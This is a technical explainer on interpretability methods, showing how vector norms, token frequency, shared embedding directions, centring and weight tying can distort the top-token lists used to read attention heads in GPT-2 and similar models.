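# Token frequency and position artefacts in the top-token lists of attention heads

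## What a head's top list is and how it can mislead

A language model such as GPT-2 is a transformer, a neural network that reads a text and predicts what comes next. Its attention heads carry information from earlier places in the text to the current one. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and GPT-2 medium has 384. To find out what a head does, researchers often start with a ranked list of tokens, the words and word fragments that the model works with. They score tokens against the head's weights or record where the head attends in real text, then read the top few dozen entries.

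Some of these top lists look informative. One head in GPT-2 medium has a list full of pairs like "women" and "Marie", and another pairs British spellings such as "realise" with "Whilst". Other lists contain only numbers, or mostly very common words. The heads behind them may deal with numbers or common words, but the scoring method can also put such tokens at the top regardless of what the head does when the model runs.

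### From tokens to a head's output

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or numerals. The vocabulary is fixed, with about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2 and about 130,000 in Llama-3.1. Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input. These vectors are the rows of a matrix $E$, and in GPT-2 small each has $d = 768$ components.

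At each position in the text, the model keeps a running vector. It starts as the embedding of the token there (GPT-2 also adds a vector for the position), and each layer reads it and adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and stress that it is just the sum of the embedding and the layers' outputs. At the end, the model scores each vocabulary item as the next token by taking the dot product of the final vector with that item's unembedding vector, a column of a second matrix $U$. GPT-2 uses the same vectors for embedding and unembedding, so there $U = E^\top$, while other models learn the two matrices separately.

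An attention head has to settle where to look and what to bring back, and Elhage and colleagues showed that the two come apart cleanly. Write $x_i$ for the running vector at position $i$, as a row. The head gives each earlier position $j$ (and position $i$ itself) the score

$$x_i\, W_{QK}\, x_j^\top / \sqrt{d_{head}}$$

and a softmax turns the scores for position $i$ into attention weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to 1. The head then adds

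$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, x_j\, W_{OV}$$

to the running vector at $i$. So the QK matrix decides which positions the head attends to, and the OV matrix decides what it writes when it attends to them. Both are $d \times d$, but each is the product of two thin matrices with an inner dimension $d_{head}$, 64 in GPT-2 small, so a head reads from and writes to a small part of the space.

To justify treating the two separately, Elhage and colleagues suggest a thought experiment in which you run the model once, save the attention weights, and run it again with those weights frozen. In their attention-only models, the next-token scores are then a linear function of the input tokens. But you can't tell from $W_{OV}$ alone whether the head ever attends to a given token.

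### The token-pair matrix

A $768 \times 768$ matrix means nothing to a human reader. Multiplying it by embeddings on one side and unembeddings on the other gives a matrix with a row and a column for every vocabulary item:

$$M = E\, W_{OV}\, U, \qquad M_{s,t} = e_s\, W_{OV}\, u_t$$

If a head puts all its attention on one position, and the running vector there is the embedding of token $s$, then $M_{s,t}$ is how much the head adds directly to the score of token $t$ as the next token. The head promotes $t$ when this entry is large and positive, and suppresses $t$ when it is large and negative. The corresponding matrix for attention is $E\, W_{QK}\, E^\top$, whose entry for $s$ and $t$ measures how strongly a position holding $s$ attends to an earlier position holding $t$, before the softmax normalises the scores across positions.

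Elhage and colleagues worked out these products for toy models with one or two attention layers and no other layers. (They use column vectors, so they multiply in the opposite order.) In a one-layer model, the running vector that a head reads is an embedding, and the matrices describe the head fully, apart from position and layer normalisation, which rescales a vector before a layer reads it. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended the method to every layer of full-sized GPT-2 models. They argue that all layers add to the same running vector, so it should be sensible to interpret any of them in terms of the vocabulary.

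Projecting onto the output vocabulary assumes that intermediate states are in the same space as that vocabulary, and this assumption becomes less reliable further from the output. By layer 19, the vector at a position that began as "Paris" holds much more than "Paris". The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) names this assumption as the main limitation of this kind of projection. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) scored heads in six models on 20 chosen relations, such as country to capital, and found recognisable operations mostly in the middle and upper layers.

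The same work is good evidence that $M$ holds real information. When Elhelo and Geva switched off the heads in Pythia 12B that scored highest for country to capital, the model's accuracy at naming capitals fell from 0.97 to zero, while switching off random heads left it at 0.95. But they began with known pairs and checked how highly a head ranked them, whereas someone reading a top list begins with no pairs in mind and takes the highest-scoring entries in the matrix. For a vocabulary of 50,000, the matrix has about 2.5 billion entries, so a list of 50 pairs shows one in every 50 million.

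### Three lists that go by the same name

Dar and colleagues picked heads by hand and, for each one, printed the 50 token pairs with the highest entries in these weight-based matrices. Making such a list requires no input text, but it still involves choices. The researchers dropped pairs of a token with itself from some lists, and in others they kept only tokens that occur in a collection of film reviews.

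Several of their lists are puzzling. For head 9 in layer 0 of GPT-2 medium, the top QK pairs are all numerals: 59 with 27, 212 with 39, 37 with 26. For head 12 in layer 19, they are mostly recent years, paired with one another or with "ADVERTISEMENT" and "Bulletin". Common words appear in the OV lists too. In head 9 of layer 20, "on" leads to "behalf", "during" to "periods" and "under" to "regime". Those inputs are function words, which are common in any English text, yet the pairs look like a real regularity of English, so a list full of common words can still be informative.

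Elhelo and Geva raise two objections to reading off the top entries. First, tokens with long embedding vectors can score high for that reason alone, which is why some researchers divide by the length. Second, the top entries may come from only a few rows of the matrix, and so describe the head's behaviour on only a few tokens. The layer 0 list fits the second objection well, because the same second members (27, 29, 38, 39) recur with a limited set of partners. The 50 pairs therefore provide far fewer than 50 separate pieces of evidence.

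QK lists can also mislead because a list of the top entries of $E\, W_{QK}\, E^\top$ ranks pairs from different queries together. The softmax works within one query, on the scores that a single position gives to the positions before it. Adding 10 to all of those scores leaves the attention weights unchanged, but it raises every pair with that query token by 10, which can move those pairs above pairs from other queries. Elhage and colleagues warn that QK weights are not comparable between different queries and that no normalisation is clearly right.

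A different sort of list gives the tokens nearest to a head's output directions. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, made such lists for GPT-2 small. They centred the tokens' unembedding vectors, scaled them to equal length, and measured how much of each vector lies in the 64-dimensional space that a head can write to. They then listed the top ten tokens for each head. The lists show single tokens without any input text. The score is the length of a projection and has no sign, so a token that the head pushes down can rank as high as one that it pushes up. One head's list is largely political words, another's is personal pronouns, and a third's is punctuation like "?" and "!". For induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by looking up what followed the current token last time, the lists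 are often numbers.

Yamagiwa and colleagues do not claim to have found the heads' functions this way. They point out that the political list does not establish that its head makes political words more likely. They also ran the model over OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, and added up what each head's output promoted. The totals were not meaningful, because so many of the contexts were unrelated to the head's top tokens.

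The third kind of list shows the tokens or pairs to which the head gives the most attention when the model runs on real text. Of the three, only this kind records what a head did, but it depends on the text as well as the head. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) recorded the attention of BERT, an earlier transformer, over 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Often more than half of a head's attention went to full stops, commas and the special markers that BERT's input format puts around each passage.

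*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports a newer count covering all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B. The count excludes attention to the "sink", a token that receives a head's attention when the head has nothing to fetch. Half of the remaining attention went to the current token and the 64 positions before it, and 17.3% went to function words and similar tokens further back. Lists of the most-attended tokens for such heads can therefore be expected to contain many common words.

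### Common words and numerals in the vocabulary

A few words make up most of any text. In *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, Chung and Kim (2025) found that the 2,500 most frequent words account for 74.4% of one large training collection and 75.5% of another. Larger vocabularies increase the imbalance, because a vocabulary of 24,000 already has a single token for nearly every common word and the tokens added beyond that are mostly rare.

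This skew affects the lists differently. In recorded attention, "the" has thousands of chances to appear for every one that a rare surname gets. In $M$, each vocabulary item has exactly one row and one column, so "the" has no more chances than a rare word fragment. If common words crowd the top of a weight-based list, the reason must be something about their vectors or the head, rather than extra chances to appear.

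Numerals take up a surprising share of some vocabularies. *Integer tokenization is insane* (2023) reports that 916 of the first 10,000 integers have their own token in GPT-2, about one fiftieth of the vocabulary. They include every integer up to 521 and the years from 1930 to 2020, which occur often in the training text. That share matters, but it does not explain a list made entirely of numbers. If the top pairs were drawn at random from the vocabulary, both members would be numerals about once in 2,500 pairs, but the layer 0 list has 50 such pairs in a row.

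The tokenizer also limits what a list can contain. *A new class of glitch tokens* reports that GPT-4o's tokenizer has a token for every number below 1,000 and none for larger numbers. A list of four-digit years could therefore never appear for that model, even if one of its heads handled only dates.

### A distorted list and a head that responds to frequency

People use "frequency effect" to mean two things. One is an artefact of the list, where a token's frequency affects its score even though the head doesn't use frequency when the model runs. The other is a head that responds to how common a token is, in which case a list sorted by frequency describes the head correctly.

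Some heads do prefer rare tokens. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) found one in the first layer of every translation model they examined, and it mattered far more to the model's predictions than any other head in that layer. In models trained on film subtitles, it pointed to the rarest token of the sentence in 66% of cases and to one of the two rarest in 83%, counting only sentences whose rarest token was outside the 500 most common. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024) describes an early head that prefers distinctive tokens such as "Washington" and "Subscribe" to punctuation. Its attention to tokens has a correlation of −0.97 with their frequency in the training text. The preference is hard to doubt, but the correlation probably overstates how closely the head tracks the frequency of individual tokens, because it was calculated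 from attention pooled by frequency rank, which smooths out differences between them.

A frequency effect can be a real part of how a head works and still make its top list misleading. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) splits the attention score into parts, one of which depends only on the token that receives the attention. This part has a rank correlation with token count of −0.68 for one head and −0.31 for another, so rarer tokens tend to get a higher score whatever the query token is. The effect belongs to the score that the head uses, so it is not merely an artefact. But it would also raise the same rare tokens in every row of a QK list, and could hide the head's preferences for particular pairs.

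Token frequency can also affect how well a head works even when the head's function is unrelated to frequency. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites work by Niu and colleagues in which induction heads copied rare tokens less reliably than common ones, although they follow the same rule for every token.

The list of years for head 12 in layer 19 is compatible with several of these explanations. The head may link dates to dates, the vectors for recent years may score high against almost anything, or a few query tokens may have raised the scores across their whole rows. The list would look the same in each case, so a top list of only years, or only function words, doesn't by itself show which explanation is right.

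## How vector length and shared directions shape the list

Some explanations for a list of years or function words follow from the arithmetic of the scores, before anyone looks at a trained model. Each entry of the token-pair matrix is a dot product of two vectors: $e_s W_{OV}$, which the head writes when it reads token $s$, and $u_t$, the unembedding of token $t$. A dot product equals the two lengths multiplied together and then by the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so

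$$M_{s,t} = |e_s W_{OV}|\;|u_t|\;\cos\theta_{s,t}$$

where the bars stand for length, or norm. Only the cosine depends on how well these two particular tokens match. The length of $e_s W_{OV}$ multiplies every score in the row for $s$, and the length of $u_t$ multiplies every score in the column for $t$.

### Long rows and long columns

Suppose that one source token has a row vector of length 2, while all other row vectors and all unembeddings have length 1. If the best cosine in the long row is 0.30 and the fiftieth-best is 0.20, their scores are 0.60 and 0.40. If the best cosine in the rest of the matrix is 0.35, its score is also 0.35, so the top 50 pairs all come from the long row. The list then describes the head on only one token in 50,000, although other rows contain closer matches. One row fills the whole list whenever its $k$-th highest score is higher than every score in the other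 rows. This is how the few-row lists that worried Elhelo and Geva can arise.

A long unembedding has the same effect on a column, so the token appears with many different partners. In the list that Dar and colleagues printed for head 13 in layer 19 of GPT-2 medium, the fragment "senal", the end of "arsenal", appears in about a dozen of the 50 pairs, mostly as the second member. Its partners include "R", "Rs", "RF" and "RAL". The length of its unembedding may partly explain why it appears so often, but not why its partners all begin with R. Dar and colleagues describe the head as linking a word's first letter or consonant to its last token, which still looks right.

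Length also magnifies negative scores. A token with a long unembedding and no particular relation to the head should therefore appear among the most suppressed tokens for some sources and among the most promoted for others. Printing both ends of the ranking is an easy way to check for this.

The length of a row, $|e_s W_{OV}|$, is the length of the embedding multiplied by the factor by which the head stretches or shrinks it. That factor describes the head's effect, and Elhelo and Geva use it to choose which tokens to inspect. The embedding's length is less reliable as evidence about the head, because the model rescales its running vector before the head reads it. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, a manual page for a software library that researchers use to study the insides of models, gives the steps of layer normalisation: subtract the mean of the vector's components,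 divide by their root mean square, then apply learned weights and a learned offset. If the running vector were only the embedding, doubling its length would not change what the head reads.

Dar and colleagues leave layer normalisation out of their calculation because, they say, it changes only the magnitude of an update, not its direction. This is reasonable when you read one row at a time, since rescaling a row doesn't reorder it. But a list of the top pairs compares rows, so magnitude can decide which rows appear at all. Normalisation also doesn't completely remove the effect of an embedding's length in the running model. GPT-2 adds a position vector before the first normalisation, and the input to later layers is a sum that includes the output of every earlier layer. A longer embedding makes up a larger share of that sum.

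### Why short lists exaggerate length

Long vectors can also dominate the results when recommendation and search systems look for the items with the highest dot product against a query. *Understanding and Improving Proximity Graph based Maximum Inner Product Search* (2019) found that the longest 5% of items made up 89.5% of the true top-ten results in a music dataset, 87.5% in a set of word vectors, and 93.1% and 100% in two image datasets.

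Longer vectors dominated the top results even in the music dataset and one of the image datasets, where most items had a length close to the maximum. Between any two items, the longer one was only modestly more likely to have the larger dot product. The dominance grew with the number of items in the collection.

As a rough model, suppose that a token's scores across all source tokens follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and that token A's unembedding is 20% longer than token B's. A's scores are then spread 20% more widely, so A is about twice as likely as B to score more than two of B's standard deviations above zero. The cut-off for the top ten in a single row of 50,000 is near 3.5 of these standard deviations, and A is about eight times as likely as B to exceed it. For the top 50 in the whole matrix, the cut-off is near 5.5, and A is about 120 times as likely to exceed it.

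Real entries are neither normally distributed nor independent, so the figures are only a guide. But they suggest that if vector lengths vary even slightly, a top-50 list from the whole matrix is about the least reliable list to use. Variation in length affects lists for single rows much less.

### Subtracting the average unembedding

Like differences in vector length, a component that the vectors share can distort a list. The usual remedy for a shared component is centring, which means subtracting the average vector from each one. The effect depends on which set of vectors you centre.

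Start with the unembeddings. Write $u_t = \bar u + v_t$, where $\bar u$ is the average unembedding and $v_t$ is what distinguishes token $t$. Then

$$M_{s,t} = e_s W_{OV}\,\bar u + e_s W_{OV}\,v_t$$

The term with $\bar u$ doesn't involve $t$, so it adds the same amount to every score in the row. Subtracting it shifts the whole row without changing its ranking. The model's predictions don't change either, because adding a constant to all the inputs of a softmax doesn't affect its output. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) states, as a proposition about the output layer, that centring leaves the next-token probabilities the same for any final vector.

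*Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses the same fact during training, where very large scores can cause rounding errors and instability. Its method subtracts the average output embedding after every training step. This makes the mean score zero without changing the spread of the scores, the probabilities or the loss.

So centring the unembeddings can't rescue a row that has "the" at the top. It removes only what all tokens share equally. If some unembeddings reach much further than others along a common direction, that difference survives. (Cosines are another matter. Centring changes both the lengths and the angles of the unembeddings, so it can reorder a row that you have ranked by cosine.)

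Centring can change a list drawn from the whole matrix, however, because the constant $e_s W_{OV}\,\bar u$ differs from row to row. TransformerLens recommends centring partly so that components which "just add something to every logit" (a token's raw score before the softmax) don't mislead researchers. In an uncentred matrix, a source token whose row has a large constant can take many places in the top 50 even if the head barely distinguishes between output tokens.

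Two people who multiply out $E\,W_{OV}\,U$ for the same head can get different scores and different top pairs, depending on the software loader they used. The older loader in TransformerLens centres weights by default and merges the learned weights of layer normalisation into the neighbouring matrices. The loader that version 3 recommends keeps the original weights unless the user asks for the old behaviour. The model gives the same next-token probabilities with either set of weights.

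### Subtracting the average embedding

Centring the embeddings does something else. Write $e_s = \bar e + d_s$, where $\bar e$ is the average embedding and $d_s$ is what distinguishes token $s$. Then

$$M_{s,t} = \bar e\,W_{OV}\,u_t + d_s\,W_{OV}\,u_t$$

The term with $\bar e$ varies with $t$ but not with $s$, so it adds the same list of scores to every row. The vector $\bar e\,W_{OV}$ is the head's default output. Because attention weights add up to 1, the head writes this vector in full wherever it attends:

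$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,(\bar e + d_j)\,W_{OV} = \bar e\,W_{OV} + \sum_j A_{ij}\,d_j\,W_{OV}$$

Here $d_j$ belongs to the token at position $j$, and the running vectors are plain embeddings. TransformerLens uses the same reasoning for a different constant, the value bias, which is a fixed vector that a GPT-2 head adds to every value vector it computes. The bias adds the same vector to the head's output wherever the head attends, so the library can move it out of the head and into a single offset for the layer.

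If the default output is large, every row shows much the same tokens at the top, and a reader could mistake them for the head's response to a particular source token. Subtracting $\bar e$ removes the default output from every row, which can change the ranking. Each row then shows how reading $s$ instead of an average token changes the scores. In another part of their work, Dar and colleagues subtracted the average embedding when searching for weights tied to a topic such as units of measurement, and reported that this made the results easier to interpret.

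The algebra holds if you split the embeddings around any fixed vector, so you have some choice of which average to use. The plain average gives a rare fragment the same weight as "the". An average weighted by frequency is closer to the head's usual input. The two averages could give different default outputs and different lists.

For the QK matrix, both sides are embeddings, and the same split gives four terms:

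$$e_s W_{QK}\,e_t^\top = \bar e W_{QK}\,\bar e^\top + d_s W_{QK}\,\bar e^\top + \bar e W_{QK}\,d_t^\top + d_s W_{QK}\,d_t^\top$$

The two terms with $\bar e^\top$ on the right don't depend on $t$, so they shift whole rows and the softmax cancels them. The term $\bar e W_{QK}\,d_t^\top$ adds the same amount to token $t$'s score for every query, which is how some heads score rare tokens higher whatever the query. Only $d_s W_{QK}\,d_t^\top$ measures the specific match between query token $s$ and key token $t$, which a reader of the list probably thinks every entry measures.

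### One strong direction can fill every row

A head in GPT-2 small reads and writes through 64 dimensions, so its OV matrix is a sum of at most 64 simple parts. The singular value decomposition finds them:

$$W_{OV} = \sum_i \sigma_i\,a_i\,b_i^\top, \qquad M_{s,t} = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(e_s \cdot a_i)\,(b_i \cdot u_t)$$

Each part takes the input's component along a direction $a_i$, multiplies it by a strength $\sigma_i$, and writes the result along a direction $b_i$. It always ranks the output tokens by $b_i \cdot u_t$. The source token affects only the size and sign of the part's output.

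Suppose one part dominates, so that $M_{s,t}$ is close to $\sigma_1 (e_s \cdot a_1)(b_1 \cdot u_t)$. Every source token with a positive $e_s \cdot a_1$ then promotes the same output tokens in the same order, and every source token with a negative value reverses that order. If most embeddings share a component along $a_1$, then $e_s \cdot a_1$ has the same sign for nearly all source tokens, and nearly all rows promote the same tokens. A large $\sigma_1$ isn't enough for this, because the embeddings must also lie along $a_1$ and the unembeddings must differ along $b_1$. A weaker part of the head can dominate $M$ instead if the vocabulary lines up with it strongly enough.

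The highest pairs then combine a few source tokens with a few output tokens. Seven sources and seven outputs already make 49 pairs, so a list of 50 may contain little more than the pairings between two short lists. This sort of matrix produces repeated partners, like those in the numeral list from layer 0, but other causes can produce them too.

McCormick (2025), in *Patterns and Messages*, gives an informal example from GPT-2 small. He compared vectors from each head with the vocabulary and found that the closest tokens were often either all very frequent or all very rare. These results cluttered his tables, so he replaced them with the label "high bias". You would expect such results if many of the vectors had a large component along a single direction that separates common words from rare fragments. McCormick suggests other possible explanations, including noise and signals unrelated to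 word meaning. He also warns that replacing these lists probably hides some real results. For instance, some layer 0 heads produce vectors that closely match the token being read, and if that token is "the", a list of common words is correct.

The pattern may extend beyond text. Davis Brown reports that in VGG-16, an image classifier, the strongest singular direction was systematically harder to interpret than the others and tended to encode a fur or hair texture common to many classes.

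### Similar tokens enter as a block

If two output tokens have nearly equal unembeddings, no head can score them very differently:

$$|M_{s,t} - M_{s,t'}| \le |e_s W_{OV}|\;|u_t - u_{t'}|$$

If the vectors for "1990" and "1991" are close, anything that raises the score of one raises the score of the other by almost the same amount. GPT-2 has enough tokens for years that a tight cluster of them could fill a list of 50 single tokens. Similar source tokens also score alike, because nearly equal embeddings give nearly equal rows. In a list of pairs, eight similar years on each side make 64 combinations, which is enough to fill the list.

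A default output that happens to point towards the years would put the same block of years in the list as a head that really deals with dates. Spelling variants have a similar effect. The list by Dar and colleagues for head 9 in layer 20 pairs "under", "Under" and "UNDER" with "regime", and some of them with "regimes" too, so the same link appears several times.

### An example with five tokens

An invented two-dimensional example shows these effects together. A head reads a token and writes $(0.6, 0.8)$. The $(0.6, 0)$ part is its default output, and only the $(0, 0.8)$ part depends on the token.

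| Output token | Unembedding | Raw score | Average unembedding subtracted | Raw score divided by norm | Default output removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| the | (2.0, 0) | 1.20 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 1990 | (1.5, 0.3) | 1.14 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| 1991 | (1.5, 0.28) | 1.12 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Paris | (0.2, 1.0) | 0.92 | −0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| London | (0.1, 0.8) | 0.70 | −0.32 | 0.87 | 0.64 |

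"The" and the two years have the highest raw scores, but "the" gets its whole score from the default output, and the years get most of theirs from it. The part of the output that responds to the source token favours the cities. Someone who read only the top three tokens would miss this and conclude that the head promotes common words and dates.

Subtracting the average unembedding, $(1.06, 0.476)$, lowers every score by about 1.02 and does not change the order. Dividing each raw score by the norm of its token's unembedding puts the cities at the top and "the" at the bottom. Removing the default output also puts the cities at the top, by a much wider margin. The years stay next to each other throughout because their unembeddings differ by only 0.02 in one component.

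The order of the cities also depends on the correction. After both corrections, "London" (0.79) comes just ahead of "Paris" (0.78) because its unembedding points slightly more directly along the part of the output that depends on the source token. But that part raises the score of "Paris" by 0.80 and that of "London" by only 0.64, so the doubly corrected list does not rank the two cities by the size of the head's effect on them.

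### What the running model does with length

Dividing by the norm of the unembedding means the list no longer ranks tokens by how much the head changes their scores. The model scores each candidate token by taking a dot product with its unembedding, which it doesn't rescale first. The last layer normalisation acts on the running vector, so it affects all the tokens' scores together. If $u_t$ is twice as long, the head's output moves the score of $t$ twice as far, up or down. Dar and colleagues defend reading the largest raw values on the grounds that those values contribute most when the model adds the vector to its running total, and that the model outputs one of the tokens with the highest scores.

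The raw score therefore measures how much the head's output raises each token, while the cosine measures how closely the output points towards each token's unembedding. Yamagiwa and colleagues, who scaled the unembeddings to equal length, were studying directions. The raw score is the better measure for predicting the head's direct effect on the next token, even if it ranks "the" first. The cosine may be more useful for working out what information the head carries, but the head may hardly raise a token with a high cosine and a short unembedding.

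The default output is part of what the head writes, and removing it from the running model could change the predictions. But it doesn't show how the head's response differs between tokens.

This algebra doesn't show that trained models have long vectors for common words, or a direction that numerals share. If all unembeddings had the same length and were spread evenly across all directions, most of these distortions would be small. Some evidence suggests that real unembeddings are less uniform. Elhage and colleagues found that the embeddings and unembeddings in their wider models were concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the available dimensions. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) reports a common direction in the unembeddings that encodes how probable the model makes each token.

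Dar and colleagues accept that embeddings are uneven but argue that GPT-2's are even enough for their method. They compared the dot products between 300 random vectors before and after projecting the vectors onto the vocabulary and keeping only the 1,000 largest values. Their method, which projects with the embedding matrix and its transpose, scored 0.83, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Using the exact inverse instead of the transpose scored 0.10. The result supports their choice of projection, but it is an average over random vectors and 1,000 tokens at a time. If a head's output lies along a shared direction, its top 50 tokens could still all be years.

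## Frequency and number tokens in trained embeddings

Embeddings in trained models have unequal lengths and shared directions, and both are related to how common a token is. In GPT-2 small, rare tokens tend to have longer embeddings than common ones. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* reports a rank correlation of −0.63 between the variance of each embedding's 768 components and the token's count in OpenWebText. If the components average about zero, their variance is about the squared length divided by 768, so ranking tokens by variance is nearly the same as ranking by length.

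As its arithmetic implies, layer normalisation of the embeddings alone removes almost all of this difference, reducing the variance of the norms from 0.19 to 0.00. A list built from raw embeddings therefore favours rare tokens because of their larger norms, an advantage that the first layer mostly removes when the model runs.

Long embeddings of rare tokens probably don't explain the list of numerals from layer 0 of GPT-2 medium, since numbers like 27 and 39 are more common in web text than most tokens in the vocabulary.

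### A direction for common words

Common tokens have a different advantage on the output side. GPT-2's final layer normalisation adds a learned bias vector $b$ to the running vector, which adds $b \cdot u_t$ to the score of token $t$ in every context, where $u_t$ is the token's unembedding. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (Kobayashi et al., 2023) reports that in GPT-2 small these dot products have a rank correlation of 0.78 with word frequency in the training text.

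To see how much the models rely on this, the researchers ran GPT-2 and BERT on 5,000 passages with and without the bias. They averaged the predictions and used KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, to measure how far the average was from the word frequencies of the training text. They also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better.

| Model | Divergence with bias | Divergence without bias | Perplexity with bias | Perplexity without bias |
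|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 small | 0.14 | 0.83 | 19.4 | 65.9 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.14 | 0.34 | 14.6 | 21.3 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.14 | 0.17 | 12.7 | 13.6 |
| GPT-2 xl | 0.14 | 0.17 | 11.4 | 12.1 |

GPT-2 small relies heavily on the bias to predict common words often enough, while the two largest models rely on it very little. Yet all four models match the word frequencies equally well when intact, so something other than the bias must be mainly responsible in the larger models. Attention heads are among the candidates, but Kobayashi and colleagues do not settle the question.

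The unembeddings in a head's token-pair matrix differ along $b$, although the bias can't affect the matrix because the model adds it after every head has written its output. A head therefore raises common tokens as a group when its output has a positive component along $b$, and rare ones when the component is negative. This direction is strong in GPT-2 small, so it could plausibly explain McCormick's lists from that model of tokens that were all very frequent or all very rare.

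It is less clear how much heads write along this direction. In BERT base, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors just before the bias is added were almost perpendicular to it, with an average absolute cosine of 0.08. Random 768-dimensional vectors would give about 0.03, so the component along the bias is small but probably not zero. The figure also describes the sum of everything the model has written, so it would not reveal a head that pushes strongly towards common words if another head cancels it.

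The direction accounts for only part of what the embeddings share. Removing it from BERT base's embeddings lowered the average cosine similarity between pairs of tokens from 0.15 to 0.09.

The correlation between $b \cdot u_t$ and word frequency also changes with the training text. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained GPT-2 small further on abstracts of machine learning papers, the correlation with word frequency in the abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62, while the correlation with frequency in the original training text fell from 0.78 to 0.73. Token counts used to check a list for frequency effects should therefore come from text like the model's training data, including data from any later training.

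### Rare tokens in one list, common words in another

Frequency can therefore distort lists in favour of either rare or common tokens. A QK list from raw embeddings uses embeddings for both queries and keys, so in GPT-2 the larger embedding norms of rare tokens help them rank highly as both. In a list of OV pairs, the larger norms help them rank highly as source tokens. The frequency direction instead affects the output tokens, and favours common ones whenever the head writes towards $b$.

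GPT-2 uses the same vectors for embedding and unembedding, so rare tokens have longer vectors on the output side too. If a head writes little along $b$, rare fragments could be among both its most promoted and its most suppressed tokens. A head that writes strongly along $b$ could have common words at the top of its list and rare fragments at the bottom. Vector length is therefore an unlikely cause when common words dominate the top of a GPT-2 list.

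Neither scaling the vectors to equal length nor centring them removes the frequency direction. Yamagiwa and colleagues ignore the sign of a score in their lists, so very common and very rare tokens could both appear near the top for a head whose output space includes this direction.

### Models with one matrix and models with two

GPT-2 is a tied model, meaning that it uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to compute output logits. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 as tied too, while DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 are untied and learn two separate matrices.

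In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) compared the shared matrix of a tied OLMo-1B with the input and output matrices of an untied version. They fitted a linear map between each pair of matrices, then measured the average cosine between each token's two vectors. The tied matrix was closer to the untied model's output matrix (0.72) than to its input matrix (0.53). The same comparison between the tied GPT-Neo-2.7B and the untied Pythia-2.8B gave 0.64 for the output matrix and 0.51 for the input matrix.

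They attribute this to a stronger training signal from the output layer. During the first 1,000 steps of a tied run, about 70% of the gradient reaching the shared matrix came from the output side. They then trained a model with the input side's gradients multiplied by five. The shared matrix's similarity to an untied input matrix rose from 0.216 to 0.222, and its similarity to the output matrix fell from 0.384 to 0.369. These changes are in the expected direction, but they are small and come from single training runs.

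If a tied matrix mostly has the structure of an output matrix, its frequency direction is also present at the model's input. In GPT-2, the component along $b$ that helps the model predict "the" is also in the vector that a head reads when "the" appears in the text. This may be one reason frequency still affects first-layer attention after normalisation equalises vector lengths.

In untied models, a token's embedding and unembedding can differ completely. *Representational Capacity* (2026) reports that the two are largely perpendicular in several such models. In the untied OLMo-1B, Lopardo and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.012 between them before fitting any map. A frequency pattern in the embeddings is therefore no evidence of the same pattern in the unembeddings, or vice versa. Scoring a head's output against the input embeddings of such a model would give a list of tokens unrelated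 to those the head promotes.

The pattern of lengths in GPT-2 isn't universal either. After 10,000 training steps, the untied OLMo-1B had input norms between about 0.8 and 1.0 at every frequency. The norms in its output matrix, and in the tied model's shared matrix, rose with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then fell, so the longest vectors belonged to fairly common tokens, not to "the" or the rarest fragments. The untied input matrix had hardly moved from its starting values, so the fully trained model may look different. Earlier studies of other models found shorter embeddings for frequent tokens, as in GPT-2, but measuring the norms in each model is safer than assuming this pattern.

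### Why training separates rare and common tokens

Much of the separation follows from how a model learns its unembeddings. Let $h_i$ be the final vector at position $i$, $y_i$ the correct next token there, and $p_{t|i}$ the probability that the model gives to token $t$. The gradient of the training loss for the unembedding of $t$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_t} = \sum_i \left(p_{t|i} - [y_i = t]\right) h_i$$

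where the bracket equals 1 if $t$ is the correct token and 0 otherwise. Training moves $u_t$ against the gradient. Where $t$ is correct, $u_t$ moves towards $h_i$. Everywhere else it moves away from $h_i$, by an amount proportional to the probability that the model wrongly gave to $t$.

"The" is often the correct next token, so training pulls its unembedding many times towards the contexts where it occurs. A rare token's unembedding gets few such pulls and a very large number of small pushes away from the contexts of other tokens. These pushes are nearly the same for all rare tokens, so their unembeddings move in much the same direction.

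Yu, Song and colleagues (*Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, 2021) tested this account in a six-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia articles. The rarest fifth of the vocabulary separated from the other tokens early in training, and those other tokens then became less evenly spread. When the researchers froze the rare tokens' vectors at their starting values, a score for how evenly the whole vocabulary covered the available directions rose from 0.29 to 0.74, where 1 is perfectly even. But the model became much worse at predicting rare tokens because it could no longer learn anything about them.

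Yu and colleagues got better results with a more selective change, weakening mainly the part of the gradient that pushes rare tokens away from the contexts of more common ones. The evenness score rose from 0.38 to 0.81 and perplexity on rare tokens fell from 439 to 75, with no change in overall perplexity. This is good causal evidence that this part of the gradient matters, though the model was small by current standards.

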